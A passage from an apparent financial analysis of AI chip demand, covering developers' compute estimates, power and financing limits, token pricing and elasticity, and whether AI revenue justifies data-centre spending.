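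Nvidia's forecast of 75% revenue growth in fiscal 2028 matches the second row. If its customers get 45% more compute per dollar, they will get 1.75 × 1.45, or about 2.5 times, as much compute. Nvidia is in effect forecasting that the trend of the past two years will continue for one more. The result depends heavily on how much Rubin improves compute per dollar. If it doubles, as it did with Blackwell, buyers can keep to the trend while spending only 25% more.

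An H100-equivalent is also an imperfect unit. Epoch AI calculates it from a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations, but real performance depends on memory and the connections between chips too. Most of Epoch AI's estimates of chip numbers could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. In the year to late 2026, the world's computing capacity grew 2.6 times measured in H100-equivalents, but its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times. Using H100-equivalents alone to convert demand for agents into chip orders would therefore overestimate the orders.

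### How much compute five developers use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates the compute that five leading developers had at the end of 2025. The estimates cover research, training and inference together.

| Developer | Millions of H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own disclosure of electrical power |
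| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips and an estimate of DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | An OpenAI memo about Anthropic's power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips and an estimate of the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Mostly two known data centres |

The estimate for OpenAI is among the better supported. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) says OpenAI told investors its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI divided each year's new power among the chips Nvidia was selling at the time, allowing a few months for installation. The mix of chips matters a good deal because a gigawatt can run about 690,000 H100s or about 480,000 Blackwell GPUs, which have the capacity of 1.2 million H100s. A separate calculation from OpenAI's spending on cloud computing gave 1.64 million, close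 to the 1.74 million in the table.

The other estimates rest on weaker evidence. For DeepMind, Epoch AI estimated that 69% of Google's roughly 5 million H100-equivalents were running and attributed 46% of those to DeepMind, though that share could be anywhere from 32% to 67%. The estimate for Anthropic starts from a figure of 1.4 gigawatts that a rival gave its own investors. It implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing that year. Faster growth late in the year or cheaper chips could explain the difference.

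Only OpenAI's split between R&D and inference comes from reported figures. It was about even in 2025, while R&D had a larger share in 2024. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training. For DeepMind, Epoch AI worked from a line in Alphabet's accounts that mainly covers shared AI research and came to $16.8 billion in 2025. That figure weakly suggests around a million H100-equivalents for R&D, but much of the money pays staff, and Google's in-house chips cost it far less than rented chips cost OpenAI.

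At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together had about 3.5 million H100-equivalents. Worldwide, 12 million to 16 million were running, depending on how long buyers take to install chips, so the three companies had about 22% to 30% of the total. In May, Epoch AI put their share at 20% to 30%. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which might add another 5 percentage points to the three companies' share. Even with DeepMind and Meta's lab included, the five developers probably used less than half of the total.

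No one has published a full breakdown of the rest. Google says about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to outside customers and runs Google's own models for companies. Meta and Google also run recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos and advertisements that people see. In mid-2025, analysts guessed that these systems used half or more of Meta's GPUs. Other uses include smaller developers training their own language models, companies running models whose weights anyone can download, image and video generation, robotics and biology.

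Because this remainder is large, much of the demand for Nvidia's chips would survive a failure at any one frontier developer, and the large companies among the other buyers earn money from advertising and cloud services. Frontier developers can also keep growing for some time by renting chips that would otherwise go to these other users.

### How long developers can outgrow the chip industry

OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. OpenAI expects to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost it almost $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Both can afford this partly because their income is rising quickly. OpenAI's annualized income rose from $13 billion to more than $40 billion in twelve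 months (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*).

Epoch AI's May analysis gave a simple example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the world's total triples. Their share grows by a third each year, so it doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five.

The two companies run out of room to increase their share sooner on the newer figures. If the world's stock of compute grows 2.6 times a year, their share grows by 54% a year. It would rise from 20% at the end of 2025 to 40% in the summer of 2027 and 100% in late 2029. Their growth would have to slow well before then, since Google and Meta won't hand over the compute that runs their own businesses.

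Until then, developers can quadruple their compute each year while the world's spending on chips rises by about 70%. Afterwards, the world's total compute has to grow as fast as theirs, which takes 4 ÷ 1.45, or about 2.8 times as much money each year. From $1 trillion in 2027, investment in AI data centres and chips would have to reach $2.8 trillion in 2028 and $7.6 trillion in 2029. Aschenbrenner didn't expect it to reach $8 trillion until 2030. Epoch AI considers such growth possible only if AI has begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

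Frontier developers will more likely slow their compute growth to the industry's pace. That alone would not cut chip orders, because buyers could keep their spending level and still get about 45% more compute each year. But anyone who values Nvidia by extrapolating the growth of the largest training runs is using a rate that its sales never had to match.

Developers can also expand their training runs without renting more chips. At a quarter of peak speed, a run the size of Grok 4's would take about 23 million H100-days. Spread over 90 days, that would occupy around 260,000 H100s, or 15% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. A developer could therefore make its largest run several times bigger, provided it had enough chips in one place or could train across several sites. The size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

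Inference competes with training for the same chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate that the world's capacity to produce tokens is growing three- to fourfold a year and demand for them about tenfold. A developer short of chips may postpone a training run to serve paying customers, so training compute could stall even while Nvidia sells everything it makes.

### Power, chips and money

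AI chips and the equipment around them draw tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At Blackwell's efficiency, the 33 million H100-equivalents estimated for 2026 would need about 28 gigawatts of new capacity. OpenAI's compute quadrupled while its power tripled, so its compute per watt rose by a third. If compute per watt again rises by a third, the 83 million H100-equivalents in the trend row for 2027 would need about 50 gigawatts. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 needed little more than 20 gigawatts.

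Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of building and equipping a one-gigawatt AI data centre at about $38 billion. At that rate, 28 gigawatts cost about $1.1 trillion, close to the annual rate of roughly $1 trillion that Epoch AI expected buyers to be spending in 2026. Fifty gigawatts cost about $1.9 trillion. For 2027, the forecasts that Epoch AI reported in June had the large cloud companies spending over $1 trillion, and Wedbush later forecast $1.5 trillion for large technology companies. Other buyers would have to spend several hundred billion dollars to keep compute on its trend. This is the best reason in the data to expect slower growth in 2027, although a very efficient Rubin generation would lower both the power and the cost.

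The supply of chips and memory limits the 75% growth that Nvidia forecasts. Memory accounted for 63% of the cost of AI chips' components in May 2026, up from 52% in early 2024, so a memory shortage raises the price of compute as well as restricting its supply. Higher prices reduce the amount of compute each dollar buys, which is the denominator of the spending equation. Buyers may then spend as much as planned and receive fewer chips.

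Whether money is the tighter limit is disputed. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit, citing Anthropic's expansion. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors have since committed $34.5 billion of debt to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems for Anthropic, and lent about $15.2 billion for five data centres.

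That deal also shows how a developer's need for compute turns into a chip order. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the machines as they arrive over a little more than a year, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If the lease repays the whole debt at about 6% interest, Anthropic pays roughly $8 billion a year. The chip maker and its partners receive most of their $34.5 billion by the summer of 2027. While compute is growing, orders are therefore much larger than developers' yearly payments, and they can stop while developers are still paying for earlier orders.

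The Information argues the opposite, that capital is becoming the main bottleneck. It cites Huang's estimate that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion, and a McKinsey projection of 156 gigawatts of demand by 2030, which together imply about $7 trillion of investment. Epoch AI's case is convincing for the next year or so, because lenders have provided the money, but it is weaker beyond that. Broadcom, Google's chip partner, promised to cover most of the losses if Anthropic stopped paying, and lenders without that promise wanted 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%. The deals also came before the autumn's fall in AI shares, which has made investors less willing to take such risks.

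### Policy as a risk to demand

Governments or developers could also slow training deliberately. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic is continuing smaller research runs.

The delay should have almost no direct effect on chip sales. Anthropic rents its chips under long contracts and can use the spare capacity for experiments and customers. Final runs also use only a small share of compute. If they take a tenth of R&D compute, and R&D takes half of the developers' compute, stopping every final run at the five developers in the table would free about 5% of their chips, or 2% of the world's.

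Amodei goes further in the same essay, proposing a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. OpenAI's Sam Altman, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had backed his September call for a slowdown, but David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Congress has not passed any of these proposals.

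A much stricter law that halted all R&D at the five developers would leave about 19% of the world's compute idle if they didn't move the chips to inference. If buyers then aimed for a stock 19% smaller than the trend row's 137 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, they would need 57 million new ones instead of 83 million, and orders would be almost a third below trend. Nobody with the power to pass such a law has proposed one, and the developers would probably move many of the idle chips to inference because they are short of chips.

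The slower effect would come through cloud companies' expectations. They order chips a year or more ahead, partly because they expect better models to bring in more customers. Rules that delayed each generation of models by a few months would also delay those customers. Anthropic has already paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and a long pause of that kind could cost Nvidia more than a six-week delay in training.

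## Whether paid use of AI can support spending on inference

Each request adds to the cost of inference, so a company that loses money on each request loses more as usage grows. Inference accounted for about two-thirds of the increase in OpenAI's compute bill in 2025. A forecast of chip sales therefore depends on whether customers pay enough for AI services to cover the cost of the chips that run them.

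### How use turns into compute

Developers measure the use of their models in tokens and usually charge business customers by the token. The compute a request needs is the number of tokens multiplied by the compute per token. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token. At two operations per weight, that is 74 billion operations per token, or about 22 trillion for a 300-token answer.

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. If it produces 5,000 tokens of reasoning before a 300-token answer, the request takes nearly 18 times as much compute as the answer alone, although the user may read only the answer.

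Agents add tokens in another way, because the model rereads its earlier work at every step. Suppose a coding agent takes 50 steps, and each adds 2,000 tokens of files, test results and notes. The agent collects only 100,000 tokens, but in total it reads:

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2.55 million tokens

Anthropic charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for its Opus 5.5 model, according to Sacra's company profile *Anthropic*. At those prices, the agent's reading would cost about $10, and a chatbot question with 200 input tokens and 500 output tokens would cost about one cent. Developers reduce the bill by caching, which means storing the results of text the model has already processed. If cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, the agent's reading costs about $1.40. That is still more than a hundred times the price of the chatbot question, a little above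 Huang's estimate of 15 to 100 times.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) reconstructs weekly records from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from almost every major developer. OpenRouter's customers used 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 and 164 trillion a week by October 2026, nearly 14,000 times as many. Programming accounts for about half of the tokens that OpenRouter classifies by purpose.

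OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers who want to be able to switch models. Its data doesn't include large companies with negotiated contracts or consumer products such as ChatGPT. Google, whose products serve both groups, said in October 2025 that it was processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, up from 480 trillion that May. OpenRouter now processes 164 trillion a week, or about 700 trillion a month, which is more than half of what all of Google's products processed a year earlier.

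Chip orders have grown much more slowly than the number of tokens processed, because rereading cached text takes little compute, many requests go to small models, and newer chips and software process each token more efficiently. Token totals are good evidence that people are using AI more, but a forecast that assumed chip demand grows in proportion to them would be too high by a very large factor.

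### What customers pay

Anthropic's accounts became public when it prepared to list its shares in November 2026. Its revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third, compared with $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. About 79% of its revenue in the first nine months came from customers who pay by use, and the rest from subscriptions. The share sale raised $81 billion, according to 박's *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (2026).

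AI companies also publish annualized revenue, or run rate, which extends the sales of a recent period to a full year. Anthropic's was $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion in late May, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). Sacra puts it at $65 billion in July and estimates $80 billion at the end of October. Growth therefore slowed from about 39% a month in the spring to about 7% a month in the autumn, which would still more than double revenue in a year.

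OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the second and almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to 杨 (2026), in *曝 OpenAI 今年 Q4 营收未能跟上内部目标*. But on 3 December the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months before. This was about 20% below the company's internal target, which implies a target of about $62 billion.

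Despite the shortfall, a flat run rate of $50 billion would still give OpenAI fourth-quarter revenue of about $12.5 billion, 25% more than in the third quarter, because sales rose throughout the third quarter. But its spending plans assumed that growth would continue, and it now expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year, more than it had planned, as Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*. It has about $130 billion on its balance sheet, so it can pay its bills for now.

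Customers may have lost interest in OpenAI rather than in AI. The Journal's sources blamed a weak reception for the new GPT-6.2 model, and Forlini adds that Google's latest model has been gaining customers. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that a leading model's share of revenue on OpenRouter typically halves within twelve weeks. They attribute about four-fifths of the lost share to newer models from rival developers. If OpenAI's customers moved to Claude or Gemini, serving them still required chips.

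Anthropic's figures, however, don't show an obvious surge of new customers. Kress's figure of $81 billion in mid-November was barely above Sacra's estimate for the end of October. Both leading developers appear to have grown more slowly in the autumn than in the summer. This is limited evidence of a wider slowdown, because it covers only two months and Anthropic may not have had enough compute to serve more customers.

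OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualized revenue adds up to about $131 billion, but their figures are not directly comparable. When a cloud company sells a developer's model, the developer can record everything the customer pays or only its own share. Anthropic records the full amount, which, as Futurum Group points out, makes its revenue look larger than that of companies that record only their share. OpenAI would not tell Fortune how it calculates its annualized revenue.

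Cloud companies' AI sales shouldn't simply be added to this total, because they include what AI developers pay for compute. Microsoft put its annualized AI revenue at $13 billion in January 2025. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a capefearadvisors newsletter that draws on leaked accounts, reports that OpenAI had costs of $34 billion in 2025 and paid close to half of that to Microsoft. If a customer pays OpenAI $100 and OpenAI pays Microsoft $60 to use its chips, the two companies' sales add up to $160, but the customer has spent only $100. An estimate of what users pay should count revenue from final customers, including companies that rent chips to run their own models, and leave out payments between AI firms.

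### What cheaper tokens do to spending

AI is getting cheaper, but the measured speed depends on what the comparison holds constant. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) describes a 600-fold fall in price in under six years, comparing early models with a much better one that costs $0.10 per million tokens. It also reports that prices halve every 1.10 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class, which are falls of about 47% and 36% a year.

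Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of capability on OpenRouter fell by 71% a year between 2024 and 2026. The average price customers paid fell by only 17% a year, because they kept moving to better models. Developers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale, and instead release a new one that does more for the same money.

Kress's figure of a nearly 60% fall in token prices between May and November is much steeper than either rate. A fall of 71% a year is about 46% in six months, and 17% a year is about 9%. Her figure may reflect a different mix of models or an unusually sharp price war. If customers' average price fell by only 9%, use had to grow by 10% for spending to hold steady. With a 60% fall, use would have to reach 2.5 times its earlier level.

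Whether a lower price raises spending depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly use responds to price. For small changes, it is the percentage rise in use divided by the percentage fall in price. At an elasticity of 2, a 1% price cut raises use by about 2%. For large changes, economists often assume a constant elasticity, written ε here as a positive number. With P for price, Q for use and A for everything else that affects demand:

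Q = A × P^(−ε)

Total spending S is price multiplied by use:

S = P × Q = A × P^(1−ε)

A lower price increases spending if ε is above 1, because the exponent is then negative, and reduces spending if ε is below 1. The table applies the formula to a 60% price cut, which leaves P at 0.4 of its old level.

| Elasticity | Use is multiplied by | Change in spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.9 | −24% |
| 1.0 | 2.5 | none |
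| 1.5 | 4.0 | +58% |

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. People who expect cheaper AI to increase demand for chips often cite this effect, known as the Jevons paradox.

Chip demand also depends on why the price of tokens fell. With a price elasticity of 0.7, a 60% price cut raises token use by 90%. If the price fell because better software needs 60% less compute per token, AI companies use 24% less compute, since 0.4 × 1.9 is 0.76. If it fell because AI companies accepted lower profits, each token needs as much compute as before, so they need 90% more compute while their revenue drops by 24%.

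Nvidia would benefit from such a price war for a while because it would sell more chips, even though its customers would earn less from each one. Rising orders during a price war are therefore poor evidence that demand will last.

### Estimates of the elasticity

Mert Demirer, Andrey Fradkin, Nadav Tadelis and Sida Peng made one of the first estimates of the price elasticity of demand for AI models in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), using data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud. They found short-run elasticities just above 1, which they called preliminary, and concluded that the scope for a Jevons paradox was limited. At an elasticity of 1.1, a 60% price cut would raise spending by only about 10%.

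Zhang and colleagues estimated a lower figure, about 0.7 for a typical model. They compared the weekly market shares of 261 model versions between February 2024 and May 2026, allowing for capability, speed, the amount of text each could take in, and developer. Their 95% range for the underlying price coefficient is 0.32 to 1.07.

To isolate the effect of price on demand, an economist needs prices to change for a reason unrelated to demand. Zhang and colleagues tried using DeepSeek's cheap releases of January 2025 for this purpose, but rivals hardly changed their posted prices in response. When they repeated the calculation for every other eight-week period, they got similar answers, so they had learned nothing specific to the DeepSeek episode. They therefore treat their estimate as a comparison between expensive and cheap models. If expensive models have advantages that benchmarks miss, such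 as reliability, the estimate is too low.

An elasticity of 0.7 also seems too low because a company facing an elasticity below 1 could raise its price, sell fewer tokens and take in more money, while also spending less on compute. Developers that care about profit should not keep prices that low for long, though companies competing for customers might.

*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, describes demand as inelastic overall. Companies with important tasks pay high prices because the cost is small next to the value of the work, while hobbyists and automated systems use cheap models. Among efficient, low-priced models, use rose sharply as prices fell, and people submitted longer inputs and retried more often.

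None of these results settles what an industry-wide price fall of 60% would do. Zhang and colleagues measure how customers choose between models. A developer that halves its price and takes customers from another sells more tokens, but total sales across the industry may not rise, so demand for one model is more elastic than demand for the whole market. However, short-run estimates miss products that companies build only after compute has been cheap for a few years, so the market's long-run response could be larger than they suggest.

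Anthropic's accounts show why a growth trend alone is not enough to estimate the price elasticity of demand. Price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, yet revenue rose by $5.4 billion. Without those cuts, third-quarter revenue would have been about $17.6 billion, so use rose by roughly 52% at constant prices while the average price fell by 3.4%. Dividing the rise in use by the fall in price gives an elasticity of about 15, which is far too high because almost all of the growth came from better models, new customers and existing customers using the models for more work.

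The OpenRouter data support the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a model one standard deviation more capable, a large but realistic gap, has about 15 times the market share, while a 10% lower price increases share by only about 7%. Improving models are therefore a stronger reason to expect rising demand than falling prices are. Because customers mostly pay for improvements, spending on inference also depends on continued spending on research and training.

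### The revenue gap

After the OpenAI report, Russ Mould of the British investment platform AJ Bell said investors feared that spending was "not in line with the returns it can currently generate", according to Inquisitr. Several analysts have tried to estimate the gap.

In June 2024, Cahn calculated that $600 billion in revenue would be needed to justify the spending. He subtracted a deliberately generous guess of $100 billion for the large technology companies' AI revenue, which left a gap of $500 billion. His figures are now out of date, but later calculations also work out how much revenue would be needed.

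Bain & Company, a consulting firm, estimated in its *Technology Report 2025* that meeting demand for AI computing by 2030 would take about $500 billion of data-centre investment a year. Cloud companies can sustain capital expenditure of about a quarter of their revenue, so the investment would require $2 trillion of revenue a year. Bain expected revenue to fall about $800 billion short of that. JPMorgan's analysts estimated in November 2025 that giving investors a 10% return on AI spending through 2030 would take about $650 billion of revenue a year, permanently.

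| Calculation | Starting figure | Method | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cahn, June 2024 | $150 billion of Nvidia data-centre sales | Double for other costs, double again for margin | $600 billion |
| Bain, September 2025 | $500 billion of yearly investment by 2030 | Investment is a quarter of revenue | $2 trillion |
| JPMorgan, November 2025 | All AI investment through 2030 | 10% return | $650 billion |
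| Cahn's method, late 2026 | $430 billion of Nvidia data-centre sales | As in 2024 | $1.7 trillion |

The totals differ mainly because the analysts chose different amounts of investment and different ways to spread its cost. Each total is a reasonable answer to a slightly different question, and none is a forecast.

Revenue has grown much faster than the requirement since 2024. When Cahn wrote, OpenAI's annualized revenue was $3.4 billion, or 0.6% of his $600 billion requirement. OpenAI and Anthropic together now take in almost 8% of the current requirement of $1.7 trillion. But the gap in dollars has roughly tripled.

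The usual reply is that revenue follows capacity with a delay, since chips earn money for years. To see how much the delay matters, suppose a buyer must recover its investment over five years with a 10% return. Each $1 trillion spent then has to bring in:

$1 trillion × 0.10 ÷ (1 − 1.10⁻⁵) ≈ $264 billion a year

That is the income needed after electricity, staff and other running costs. Epoch AI expected AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026 and found that large cloud companies' capital spending had been growing about 70% a year. Working backwards at that rate gives rough figures for earlier years. The last column assumes that each year's equipment is in use by the start of the next.

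| Year of spending | AI capital spending | Yearly income it needs | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $350 billion | $91 billion | $91 billion |
| 2025 | $590 billion | $155 billion | $246 billion |
| 2026 | $1 trillion | $264 billion | $510 billion |

These figures may be somewhat high. According to Ehsan, large cloud companies had planned to spend about $545 billion specifically on AI in 2026, so spending would reach $1 trillion only if they raised their plans or others spent a lot.

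By this estimate, the data centres in use during 2026 need to earn about $250 billion, not $1.7 trillion. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute this year, and Anthropic was spending at a rate of about $39 billion a year in the third quarter. Together they pay data-centre owners about $90 billion a year, which is over a third of the required income, although this money also has to cover running costs. The two companies probably used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share has grown since, so they seem to be paying roughly their share of the required income.

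The rest has to come from other users of AI chips, such as Google's and Meta's advertising systems and cloud customers running their own models. Nobody outside those companies can see how much of their income AI produces. If a better recommender system leads people to watch more videos, the gain appears in Meta's advertising revenue, and none of the gap calculations measure it well.

The delay accounts for much of the gap, but income has limited time to catch up. When the equipment bought in 2026 is running, the required income will have doubled within a year to about $510 billion. Anthropic's autumn growth rate would be enough to keep up, but OpenAI's would not. If buyers kept spending $1 trillion every year, the required income would level off at about $1.3 trillion after five years.

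### Evidence that inference pays for itself

Gross margin on paid use is the most direct test, since it shows whether customers pay more than it costs to serve them. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter, or 58% of revenue, according to Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026). That cost includes research and training, but even if all of it had gone to serving customers, 42% of revenue would have been left. If only half had gone to serving customers, 71% would have been left. Cloud companies' commissions and customer support would reduce both figures.

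Before the accounts came out, PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated that Anthropic's gross margin was about 44% in the second quarter. Anthropic's total spending on compute was only 48% of its revenue that quarter, so the true margin was higher unless other direct costs were substantial. Anthropic probably earns a healthy margin on the tokens it sells.

OpenAI's position is weaker, and free use is one reason. It spent about half of its $16.3 billion compute bill on inference in 2025, which left roughly 38% of its $13.1 billion revenue. That inference also served people who pay nothing, so the margin on paying customers alone must be higher. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, and OpenAI's advertising brings in $3 billion a year at the current pace, or about $3 per weekly user.

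An AI company with a good margin on inference can still lose money, because it has to keep replacing its models. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, at a gross margin of 60%, a model that cost $1 billion to develop would need annualized revenue of about $2.6 billion to $3.1 billion four weeks after its launch to earn enough before rivals overtake it. OpenAI is far from covering such costs. Its adjusted operating margin improved from −150% in the second quarter to −109% in the third, when it still spent $2.09 for every dollar of revenue.

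Anthropic is close to covering its costs. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Excluding share-based pay and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations, Anthropic made an operating profit equal to 15% of revenue.

Revenue per unit of compute shows whether each additional chip earns as much as the ones before it. Ideally a forecaster would divide revenue by the number of H100-equivalents in use, but developers don't publish that number regularly, so the nearest substitute is revenue per dollar of compute spending.

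| Company and period | Revenue | Compute cost | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $16.3 billion | $0.80 |
| OpenAI, 2026 | about $35 billion | $50 billion | $0.70 |
| Anthropic, first nine months of 2025 | $2.5 billion | $4.4 billion | $0.58 |
| Anthropic, first nine months of 2026 | $33.2 billion | $18.8 billion | $1.77 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

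The compute costs again include research. The estimate of OpenAI's 2026 revenue assumes slightly lower revenue in the first quarter than in the second and no growth in the fourth. Anthropic's method of recording revenue makes its ratio look better, but not by enough to explain the difference between the companies.

Anthropic's ratio fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to $1.72 in the third. Nolan attributes most of the drop to compute that Anthropic rented at short notice, which costs much more than compute under its long contracts. Anthropic spent $5 billion on this short-notice compute. If it paid twice the long-term price, the same chips on long contracts would have cost $2.5 billion less, and the ratio would have risen to about $2.30. In that case, revenue per chip increased, and the ratio fell only because Anthropic paid more rent per chip.

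Paying extra for compute at short notice also suggests unmet demand. In the spring, Anthropic agreed to rent one of SpaceXAI's data centres and part of another for up to $15 billion a year, more than it had spent on all its compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI. A company with idle chips would not do that, but a developer might also want the compute for research. A developer that is turning away paying customers could also raise its prices. Anthropic lowered its prices, and Nolan suggests it did so because of pressure from cheaper competitors. Higher token prices alongside full data centres would be much better evidence of a shortage.

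If demand weakens, developers cannot cut their compute bills as quickly as their customers can leave. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that this could put heavy pressure on Anthropic's margins. The company has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, about half of it before 2031. At the end of September, customers had contracts for only $13.8 billion of future services. Of the committed spending, $69.8 billion is due within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace. OpenAI has committed about $750 billion up to the end of the decade, according to 박, with less revenue than Anthropic to pay for it.

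## Who pays for the chips and how long they last

OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to spend far more on compute than they take in, so someone else has to pay for the chips when they arrive. Most of the money comes from the cash flow of a few very large companies, and the rest comes from lenders, investors and, increasingly, Nvidia. Nvidia earns the same revenue from a sale whoever pays, but orders that depend on credit can stop much faster than orders paid for from cash flow.

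### The large cloud companies' cash

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The table compares the plans Fitzgerald collected in October with operating cash flow, the money a business brings in from its ordinary activities before investment. The cash-flow figures come from the companies' accounts for the four quarters of 2025.

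| Company | Planned capital expenditure, 2026 | Operating cash flow, 2025 | Plan ÷ cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $140 billion | 1.6 |
| Google (Alphabet) | $195–205 billion | $165 billion | 1.2 |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $161 billion | 1.1 |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | $116 billion | 1.2 |
| Total | $720–740 billion | about $580 billion | 1.3 |

Operating cash flow has to grow by about a quarter this year to cover the spending. It has been growing, and *Analysis-AI investment boom puts Big Tech’s free cash flow under pressure* (Murugaboopathy and Dogra, 2026) found in July that the companies were starting to show returns on their AI investments. But *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Leads Big Tech's AI Spending Surge* (Prior, 2026) puts the combined free cash flow of five large technology companies at $33 billion, down from $213 billion three years ago. *Big Tech Now Spends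 More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the five biggest companies' operations no longer cover their spending. The last two can both be right, because some totals for capital expenditure include leased equipment that a company pays for over many years.

Oracle is the least able to cover its spending with cash from its operations. It planned to spend about $50 billion in the year to May 2026, but its operations had brought in only $20.8 billion in cash the year before. In February 2026 it announced that it would raise $45 billion to $50 billion that year by selling bonds and new shares.

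The four companies in the table had already spent over $515 billion by the end of September. Their plans leave $205 billion to $225 billion for the last quarter, about the same as in the third, when spending rose 22%. The pause in growth is partly due to late delivery by outside suppliers of data-centre capacity, which led Microsoft to cut its plan by $5 billion.

By the end of October, the companies had given only early, mostly qualitative indications of their 2027 spending. Colette Kress told analysts on Nvidia's August 2026 call that the top five cloud companies would probably spend nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. If their operating cash flow just covers the $800 billion and then grows by 20%, they would have $960 billion in 2027 and need another $340 billion from lenders or shareholders, before paying any dividends.

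Lenders would probably provide that much, since four of the five have modest debts for their size. But the companies also have obligations that do not yet count as debt. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Moody's, a credit rating agency, had found $662 billion of data-centre leases that the five had signed but that had not yet begun. That is almost as much as the four companies in the table plan to spend this year.

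Nvidia's sales to large cloud companies were $60.1 billion in its latest quarter, equal to about 29% of what those four companies spent. The rest went to buildings, power equipment, memory, their own chips and other suppliers' products. A cut in capital expenditure would not necessarily reduce Nvidia's sales by the same proportion, because a company can stop building data centers and still buy chips for the ones it has finished.

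### Buyers who borrow

Nvidia's sales to data-centre customers other than the large cloud companies rose 195%, or about $31 billion, to $47.5 billion. Sales to the large cloud companies rose by $25 billion, so the other customers provided more than half of the growth. Some of them have plenty of money, but the AI cloud companies among them mostly buy their chips on credit.

An AI cloud company usually signs a customer to a multi-year contract, then takes the contract to a lender, who looks mainly at whether the customer will pay. The company buys the chips with the loan and repays it from the customer's rent. Nick Robbins of CoreWeave said in a sponsored article in The Information that capital markets would always finance contracts with investment-grade customers, those that rating agencies consider unlikely to default. Nebius, a rival, has a contract under which Meta must buy any of the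 capacity that Nebius does not sell to others, so its lenders are in effect relying on Meta.

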